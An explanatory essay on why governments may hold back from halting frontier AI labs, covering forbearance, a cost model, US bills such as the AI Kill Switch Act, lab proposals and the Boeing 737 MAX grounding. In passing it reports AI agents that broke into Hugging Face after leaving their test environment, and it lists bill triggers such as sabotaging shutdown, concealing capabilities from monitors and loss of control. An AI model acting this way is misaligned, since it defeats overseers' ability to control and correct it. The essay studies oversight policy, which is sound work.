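# Political and national-security costs that deter governments from halting leading AI firms

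## What is a government halt, and why might an official decide against one?

A government halt is a binding order to a company to stop an activity that officials judge too dangerous to continue. Aviation authorities issue such orders against aircraft types, and bank supervisors issue them against failing banks. In AI, a halt would apply to one or more frontier labs, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that develop the most capable general AI models. It would require them to stop training, using or selling an AI system, or to stop operating altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the usual reasons for wanting this power: AI systems that escape human control, misuse by people seeking weapons or planning cyberattacks, an arms race between states, and extreme concentration of power.

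An official with the power to halt a leading AI firm may still decide against it. Doing so may anger the firm's customers and investors, slow an economy that has come to rely on its products, and seem to give China an advantage. Officials might therefore hold back even with good evidence of danger, but this is hard to test, partly because "a halt" can mean many different things, some with fairly mild consequences.

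### Kinds of halt

A government can order a halt at any stage of an AI model's development or use. The developer first trains the model, in a long initial run called pre-training and then in a post-training phase that refines its behaviour. Its staff may then use the model internally, for instance to speed up research. Public access usually comes last. A training halt stops the making of new models while existing ones stay in use. A deployment halt withdraws a model from users, as happened in June 2026 when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. An order could also forbid a firm to use an unreleased model in its own research without affecting its public product, or it could close the firm.

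A deployment halt cuts revenue and service the same day. A training halt takes away nothing that customers already have, and its losses fall on investors in the next model and people who would have used it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds a proposal around this difference. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation whose researchers favour international limits on training, argues that leaving existing models in use would lower both the material and the political burden of restraint. Large training runs are also much easier to find and stop, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips), while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. But once a developer has trained a dangerous model, as Barnett and colleagues point out, a rule about training is largely ineffective against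 it, and the restriction has to cover inference, the running of the model.

The scope of a halt matters as much as its target. If a government halts one lab, customers can move to a competitor, which limits the economic loss. But the competitor may be building something just as dangerous, in which case the halt prevents very little. Halting every lab in the country avoids that problem, but a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett concludes that almost any kind of sustained restraint needs international verification, which no single government can establish by order.

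Halts also differ in length. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) has the most detailed scheme for this, although it concerns a hypothetical project run by the US government, not the regulation of private firms. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. A written justification might go to internal monitors within the hour and, if the threat looked credible, to the project's board and a senior executive-branch official within several more hours. The board would normally decide whether to resume, though the President could also order an immediate stop. More senior people would therefore have to answer for longer stops. The scheme also has checkpoints before pre-training, after it, before internal use and before any expansion of the model's access to other systems. At each checkpoint, work stays stopped until a supermajority of the board votes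 to continue. This reverses the usual position of a regulator, who must act to stop something. It probably changes the politics too, because withholding approval draws less attention than ordering a stop.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests a device, when the ability to stop a system depends mostly on institutional rules about who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Existing law has little of this structure. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully specified when operation may resume. That omission affects the cost of a halt, because a firm and its customers can plan around a three-week halt but can hardly plan around one with no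 stated end.

### Champions, forbearance and capture

A national champion is a domestic firm whose success a government treats as part of the country's strength. The term describes the government's attitude more than the firm's size. Because of that attitude, halting such a firm can look like a loss to the nation as well as a loss of sales.

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power when the conditions for using it are met. It can benefit society, although Legal Business' *Covid-19 and City regulators*, a comment on British financial supervision, calls it "something of a dirty word". Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, model a supervisor who discovers an unsound bank. Closing the bank reveals that the supervisor screened badly, so depositors lose faith in every other bank the same supervisor approved, and useful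 banks may fail too. Keeping the weak bank open can then be better for society. This result holds only for supervisors of middling reputation, because a trusted supervisor can close the bank without starting a panic, and a thoroughly incompetent one oversees a banking system that brings no social benefit. Morrison and White contrast their model with an earlier one by Boot and Thakor, in which the supervisor keeps the bank open to protect a career and forbearance is never the best policy.

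Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator toward the interests of the industry it oversees. Under a more exact definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the steering must be consistent or repeated, lead away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By that standard, a single refusal to halt a lab is not capture, and neither is a refusal that comes from fear of the voters. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists subtler routes: the industry's greater expertise, its power to set the agenda, and the revolving door, meaning the movement of people between an industry and its regulators.

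Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, treats regulatory capture as a matter of degree and suggests using the statutes Congress has passed to identify the public interest. That standard is mostly missing for AI halts. As Perez notes, Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, so there are few written conditions for judging whether an official has held back from ordering a halt.

### A simple model of the decision

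The choice an official faces can still take a rough arithmetical form. The expected benefit of a halt is:

expected harm avoided = probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that the halt would prevent

A halt also has a social cost, which is the output the country loses plus any loss of security. Society benefits from a halt when the harm avoided exceeds this cost. But the official also bears a political cost that society does not, in anger from superiors, legislators, donors and voters, and so orders a halt only when the harm avoided exceeds the two costs combined. To compare the political cost with the others, we can express it as the amount of public harm the official would tolerate to escape it. In this model, officials give full weight to public harm, which is a generous assumption.

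In an invented example, a harm of size 40 has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, and a halt would prevent half of it, so the expected harm avoided is 0.1 × 40 × 0.5 = 2. The halt has a social cost of 1, so society would gain from it. But the official also counts a political cost of 1.5, which brings the total to 2.5, and declines. This refusal is forbearance that serves the official. If the social cost were 3, the official would also decline, but this would be justified restraint, because the halt would cost society more than it saved even if no donor or legislator complained.

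The case for a halt depends heavily on the share of harm it would prevent, a factor often missing from public debate. If rival labs would do most of the same harm anyway, so that the halt prevents a tenth of it instead of half, the harm avoided drops from 2 to 0.4 and the halt is no longer justified, even if no one's career is at risk.

The closest published model to this one concerns banks. *Politically Robust Financial Regulation* (Agur, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models a government that must decide whether to shut an insolvent bank or let it gamble on a recovery that will probably fail. The government weighs the public's losses plus a political penalty, such as an election defeat, which it suffers if the public learns that the bank is insolvent. Shutting the bank always reveals the insolvency. If the government lets the bank gamble, it avoids the penalty only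 if the gamble succeeds and the public has not found out in the meantime. When the penalty is close to zero, the government always shuts the bank. When the penalty is large and the public is poorly informed, the government may prefer to let the bank gamble with what is effectively taxpayers' money.

The government in Itai Agur's model gives no weight to the bank owners' profits. The distortion comes entirely from the public's power to punish what it only partly understands, so a political cost can exist without lobbying. While the bank's insolvency is only a possibility, a government may sincerely legislate against gambles. Once the bank is insolvent, allowing it to gamble is the only way left to escape the public's punishment, and the same government becomes more lenient. An official who promises in advance to halt any lab that crosses some danger threshold could face the same temptation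 when a lab crosses it. Agur's remedies are a better-informed public and a regulator independent enough to feel less of the pressure. The analogy is limited because the danger of an AI model may stay in dispute, whereas a bank's solvency can eventually be measured.

Doing nothing can also hurt an official politically. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) uses game theory to simulate regulators and AI companies. Its regulators drift into inaction as the cost of regulating rises past a threshold, but become more willing to regulate as the reputational loss from failing to do so grows. In another game-theoretic model, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators gain when people adopt AI, for example through sales taxes, and incur costs when they regulate and when they punish. These results follow from assumptions rather than observations of real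 officials, but they suggest that the political cost in the arithmetic above should be a net figure, the political damage from ordering a halt minus the damage from being blamed for not ordering one.

An official's net personal cost from a halt can be negative, meaning that the official gains from it. If the official in the invented example stands to gain 1.5 by halting the lab, and the social cost is 3, the halt seems to the official to cost only 1.5, which is less than the avoided harm of 2. The official therefore orders the halt, and society is worse off by 1. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes one way this might happen, which it treats as the inverse of capture: a regulator with great power over the labs uses it to retaliate against firms that have lost political favour. A theory of why officials halt labs too rarely must also allow for harmful halts like this one.

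Three questions help in judging any cost that someone cites against a halt:

- Is it real? A forecast of economic ruin from the firm that would receive the order is weaker evidence than a measured loss.
- Who bears it? Lost output falls on society and belongs in an honest calculation; a lost donor falls on the official and does not.
- Does it depend on the kind of halt? The sudden loss of a service that businesses use every day is an argument against a deployment halt, and has little force against a training halt that leaves the service running.

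Who bears a cost is the hardest question to answer. An official who says that a halt would help China may be reporting a real loss of security, disguising a fear of being called weak, or quite possibly doing both.

### The difficulty of observing reluctance

Outsiders cannot tell the two refusals in the invented example apart, because neither produces an order. Governments may have been right not to order a halt, so a list of occasions on which they left AI firms alone proves little by itself.

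The largest available count covers some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which Perez had two language models from different laboratories code independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible but did not happen, either legal authority or the technical capacity to intervene was missing, so these cases don't show that officials were reluctant to act. The incidents also range across deepfakes, fraud and vehicles, which makes them poor evidence of how a government would treat a frontier lab.

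Scholars of regulation have made this mistake before. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call capture "very commonly misdiagnosed" and trace part of the habit to an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would adopt the railroads' view. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, though it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it. A lab executive's confidence that no government would dare stop the company would deserve the same caution.

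Losing a policy dispute also affects how people describe the process. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that interest groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they had a common definition of capture. Groups that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say it was. Presumably, people who campaign unsuccessfully for a halt will be quick to accuse officials of cowardice, and firms that are ordered to halt will be quick to accuse them of a vendetta.

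Better evidence would come from cases in which the danger stayed the same but the political consequences of a halt varied. Documents might show that officials accepted there were grounds for an order, then cited an election as a reason not to issue it. Or several regulators with different stakes in a firm might face the same facts, as in March 2019, when the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after other major regulators had already done so. Even then, the US regulator may have waited because it wanted stronger proof, and a regulator can demand stronger proof sincerely or because it is convenient.

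## Who in the United States can order an AI firm to stop?

No federal statute was designed to let anyone halt an AI system. Officials can use laws written for other purposes, rely on voluntary agreements with the labs, or ask a lab to stop. Congress and California are considering proposals that would change this, and some of the broadest come from the labs.

### Existing powers

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A lab could then give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Perez notes that the order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and does not specify who could order a model withdrawn. Its firmest enforcement provision directs the Attorney General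 to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The White House deliberately left licensing out of the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House chief AI adviser David Sacks secured the omission because he thought licensing would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest labs. An administration official added that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". The omission could reflect political reluctance, but a president who sincerely thought licensing would do more harm than good would have signed the same order.

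Voluntary arrangements can still delay a release. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to testing agreements between the labs and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, thinks the testing programme is now voluntary only in name, because labs need the government's approval before a release and no one can tell them how to get it. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposes that government-certified auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework. For officials, however, an informal request has advantages over an order, because it attracts less attention and leaves a court little to review.

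Officials can also use older laws, as they did with the export-control directive that took two Anthropic models offline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded from that episode that the government now had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model, but had not settled who should decide or on what evidence. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, claiming that the government could require companies to slow down today with little setup time, beginning with a mandatory temporary pause on improving their models. This may well be feasible logistically, but it is less secure legally, because the mandate would have to rest on a statute written for something else and companies could challenge it.

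State law adds little power to stop an AI firm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither law lets anyone stop the model. Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements, and the only American one is California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with labelling. If a business licensed to use an AI system alters it so that its output can no longer carry a disclosure of its origin, the developer must revoke that business's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running everywhere else.

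Perez counted generously, including powers for officials, duties on companies, and requirements to build in a means of stopping. The labs' safety frameworks commit them to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but these commitments have no legal force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends audits and internal controls but does not mention halts. By contrast, South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated institution supports it.

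How much would a new legal power achieve? Perez's data on AI incidents give a rough idea. In 972 of them nobody stopped the system:

- In 340, a stop was available and went unused. These are the nearest thing in the data to forbearance, though the party that held back could have been a company as easily as an official.
- In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require their use.
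- In 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

The middle group is large partly because Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, a stop was possible but absent in 35 cases, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. New legal authority might therefore help least with the systems that most resemble an out-of-control frontier model.

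### The bills in Congress

The most specific federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These operators would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down.

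The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the emergency power. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order and no judge would have to approve it. To issue one, the Secretary must find that one of the following has already occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
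- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The death and damage thresholds are high, but the loss-of-control category, read literally, could cover quite minor misbehaviour, so a Secretary who wanted to act would often find grounds. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the power as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text requires an incident, even when there is good evidence that a system could cause a catastrophe.

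An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill lists only ways of stopping a model in use, not orders to stop training. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this time, so a mistaken halt could last a week before the company got an answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

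Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. The fine alone might not make a very large lab obey, because its revenue from the model could exceed that amount. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably matter more.

The bill might not even apply to the Hugging Face breach, the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's exclusion for testing may not cover the breach, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A greater obstacle is that the bill applies only if the company offers the technology to outsiders.

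As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists cosponsors from both parties, mostly Democrats, and no roll-call votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), an oversight bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could perhaps still create a power to suspend a model, but it would have trouble getting the audits and reports it would use to decide when to suspend one. An outline from Trahan dated 19 November would preserve stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later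 that no revised bill text had followed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make the decision itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Casar's argument that slowing down is not enough when a system may be too powerful for people to control. Under the ban, no official would have to decide whether to halt a model that everyone agreed was superintelligent. But someone would still have to decide whether a particular model met the definition, and the pressure against halting it would shift to that decision.

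### What the labs propose

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that presented unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Shortly afterwards, the government took Anthropic's models offline.

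California then invited more detailed proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In September 2026 he issued order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems but created no binding duties. The Russian technology site iXBT describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*.

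Anthropic proposes letting the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model's deployment, internal use or further development, but only after an independent assessment confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. To keep the assessors independent, they would be paid by a state-run fund rather than by the labs they examine. Anthropic also wants "circuit breakers" that could contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer or the whole model.

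OpenAI's letter places the duty to stop on the developer, who would have to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. Depending on the case, the developer might stop a training run, isolate an agent, withdraw its access to tools or suspend a service. Developers, computing providers and businesses that deploy models would each be responsible for the operations they control. OpenAI points out that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

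Amodei returned to the federal question on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants a regulator to be able to stop individual models, even during training. Under his proposal, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could block a model's release, internal use or training if it posed an unacceptable risk to society or if its safety measures fell short of the standard for its capabilities. A much more capable new model would also have to wait some 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait.

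Amodei's position is consistent if he opposes halting the whole field and supports halting a particular model. His company, Anthropic, would benefit if rivals had to follow the same rules, which is a reason for some suspicion, but it has also slowed its own work. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and plans to test a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

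### Who would bear the political cost

The Kill Switch Act makes one named official responsible, which helps accountability but also gives a lab's supporters one person to pressure. Under the bill the Secretary "may" issue an order, so it would be lawful to do nothing even after ten deaths. The Secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order but not after deciding against one, so doing nothing would require less explanation. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring a written reason whenever a covered incident did not lead to an order.

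Anthropic's proposal for California divides the decision among an assessor who confirms the risk, an attorney general who files the case and a judge who rules on it, so each can assign some of the responsibility to the others. The official in the hypothetical example declined a halt that would have avoided a harm of 2, because the political cost of 1.5 and the social cost of 1 totaled 2.5. If a judge's approval halved the political cost, the total would fall to 1.75 and the official would go ahead. However, the attorney general would still have to choose to file, and a court case takes time.

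High thresholds for ordering a halt mean that officials rarely face the decision, and probably make it easier when they do. After an AI system has killed ten people, voters may be angrier with an official who leaves it running than with one who turns it off. But a halt at that point can prevent only later harm, so a power that can be used only after a serious incident is of little use if the first one is also the worst.

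Amodei's waiting period would apply automatically, so no official would have to order it. Legislators would face most of the political consequences once, when they voted for it. OpenAI's approach also spares officials from ordering a stop, at least until a developer fails to act. But the developer would lose revenue by stopping, so it has a reason to delay. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the iXBT article, therefore wants independent overseers to examine what a developer failed to do as well as what it did.

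### Error and abuse

All of this assumes that whoever holds the power would use it well. In the Lawfare legal article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

A mistaken order could do a lot of damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of disruption to businesses that have built frontier models into their work. The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary would only have to consider these things, and an emergency order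 would not have to wait for a backup to be ready.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, is more worried about abuse. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. He also expects the largest labs to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors, much as Sacks feared. If officials might use the kill switch to punish a lab, the lab needs the right to appeal to a judge. But if the largest labs might capture the regulator, more procedure could make things worse, because they can best afford the lawyers.

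Amodei asks for clear procedures, and when Anthropic contested the June directive, it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A court would offer the most protection against a vindictive official. In the earlier example, an official gained personally from a halt that prevented a harm of 2 but caused society a harm of 3. A judge who weighed only those two figures would refuse the order. In practice, a judge would have to estimate both from disputed technical evidence, perhaps within days.

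Perez argues that stopping mechanisms also fail when people do not use them, and gives a nonpolitical example. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though anyone could have done so without permission or expertise. The man died ten days later.

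## Why was the United States the last major regulator to ground the Boeing 737 MAX?

The officials who might have to halt an AI firm have no law written for that purpose. In March 2019, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and oversees their safety, had undisputed authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, which means barring all aircraft of that type from flying. Yet when a MAX crashed for the second time in five months, regulators in China, Europe and Canada all grounded it before the FAA did.

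The FAA said it had no evidence linking the two crashes until the third day after the second crash. Its critics suspect that it was protecting Boeing. The evidence for this is fairly weak for those three days, but somewhat stronger for the previous four months, when the FAA knew about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying.

### The first crash and the FAA's forecast

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which made it less stable in some situations, and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification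 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the software activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use an existing procedure if the aircraft's stabiliser moved by itself. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the reference because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient" to prevent a second accident.

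The FAA had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS. In December its Seattle office considered a forecast that, without a redesign, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life, or about one crash every two years. The committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety by letting the MAX keep flying after that.

The forecast implied a small risk of another crash before Boeing fixed the aircraft, which the FAA expected it to do by July. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is roughly one crash for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Only 387 aircraft were in service even by the following March, and that many would fly for a combined total of less than 250 years between the December meeting and the end of July. If the risk was spread evenly, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about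 1 in 40. In the model described earlier, the expected harm that a grounding would avoid was about five deaths. An official could sincerely have thought this too little to justify taking the aircraft away from dozens of airlines for more than seven months.

However, the forecast depended on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. If one in ten had failed to do so, the chance of a crash before the end of July would have been above 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, when FAA guidance allows four, and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

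It is also unclear how far up the agency the forecast went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he wasn't familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to identify who had known about it. Bahrami did accept that the agency had decided the redesign could wait while pilots served as the safeguard. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". That month, FAA staff in Seattle drafted a review of how the agency had certified MCAS and found that Boeing had complied with every rule.

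### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people aboard. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA instead sent other countries a notice supporting continued flights. The agency acknowledged reports of similarities to the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

On 12 March the European Union's regulator grounded the aircraft, and by the end of that day authorities in Australia, Singapore and several other countries had done the same. At 6:10 that evening Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, announced that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign authority had supplied data that would warrant action. That may well have been true, since the other regulators seem to have acted mainly on the resemblance between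 two accidents, in each of which a nearly new 737 MAX crashed within minutes of take-off.

Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite tracking data. That morning, Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. By his account, Boeing's staff overlaid the two aircraft's flight paths on a screen and showed that they matched. They also reported that a part found in the wreckage showed the wing flaps were retracted, a condition for MCAS to operate. Bahrami then told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at three that afternoon, citing the evidence from the crash site and "newly refined satellite data".

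The Transportation Department's inspector general later reviewed officials' emails from 10 to 13 March and found that they supported this explanation. According to the review, as quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March that was too crude to compare with the more detailed Lion Air data. Officials also heard that the aircraft's configuration might rule out MCAS as the cause. The FAA therefore had conflicting evidence, which Elwell's statement did not convey.

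In *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, Wallace reported for CNN that FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the crashes looked alike to them. One of them drafted an analysis that put the risk of fatalities at 13 times the FAA's standard. According to MarketBeat's *Report FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), an FAA official said this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance over three days would be about 1.4%, and the true figure was probably lower because other countries had already grounded much of the fleet.

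NBC San Diego described top officials as having overruled the engineers, but AVweb disputes that reading. Officials did reject the engineers' advice, but managers never reviewed the risk estimate. The engineer working on it lacked detailed flight data and never finished it. The officials who chose to wait also included people in the Seattle office as well as at headquarters, which makes it harder to attribute the decision to politics in Washington.

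The inspector general concluded that the FAA's decision to wait for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", though he called those processes "outdated". Among the defects, according to HSToday, the FAA had not updated its guidance for more than a decade, had little data on how pilots react to emergencies, and did not give all its engineers the same training. An agency with such procedures could have reached the same decision about an aircraft from a company with no political influence. Accident investigators have since made similar complaints about a MAX engine problem, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. They found that the FAA's risk assessments relied too much on human judgement and might not be cautious enough.

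### The evidence of pressure

Boeing is one of the largest American exporters, and the MAX was its best-selling aircraft. On 12 March 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump and assured him that the MAX was safe. The next day Trump announced the grounding himself, although the FAA held the legal power to order it.

The call is evidence that Boeing could easily reach the president, but not that doing so delayed the grounding. The FAA had taken its position the day before the call and abandoned it the day after. It is also unclear from Trump's announcement whether the White House had been pushing for or against grounding. By 13 March the United States was the only major country still allowing the MAX to fly, and a third crash would have been very hard to defend. Waiting had become politically risky, perhaps more so than grounding. The new evidence arrived within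 hours of Canada's order, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the evidence or the isolation mattered more.

Other countries' decisions help a little to explain the American delay. Chinese airlines flew more MAXs than American ones did, so China didn't move first because it had less air travel to disrupt. But China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competitor to the 737, so its officials had little to lose by grounding the MAX. Canada is a better comparison. It had far less at stake in Boeing's success than the United States did, yet it also waited until 13 March for data that connected the crashes, and it acted only hours before the FAA. Since Canada waited almost as long without a national champion to protect, a sincere wish for evidence could account for most of the American delay.

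Boeing's influence is easier to see in how the FAA certified the MAX. Under a long-standing programme, the FAA delegates much of the work of checking an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of proving that the MAX met the rules, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*. In testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA maintained that it "makes all key decisions" in certification. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

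The House committee blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" of Boeing, but that finding doesn't explain why the agency waited three days in March to ground the MAX. The finding comes from a report by the committee's Democratic staff, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the committee's Republicans calling the report "partisan". The charge is somewhat plausible, since the report came out while Trump was president, seven weeks before an election. But the FAA certified the MAX only seven weeks after he took office, so most of the oversight that the report condemns took place under President Obama.

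The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which were part of clearing the MAX to fly again. It added that senior FAA officials may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes. If they did, the inspector general's findings about the agency deserve a little less confidence, although his conclusion about the grounding rests on emails as well as interviews.

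Bahrami's career might also suggest regulatory capture. He spent four years at the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that represents Boeing, before returning to the FAA in 2017. In January 2019 a Boeing vice-president emailed him to arrange a call about Lion Air. He told the committee that he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, and the committee could not establish whether the call took place. But he said he recommended grounding the MAX as soon as he saw Boeing's comparison of the two flights. The FAA also grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 and, as it pointed out, the 737 MAX 9 "within hours" of an incident over Portland.

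### The months between the crashes

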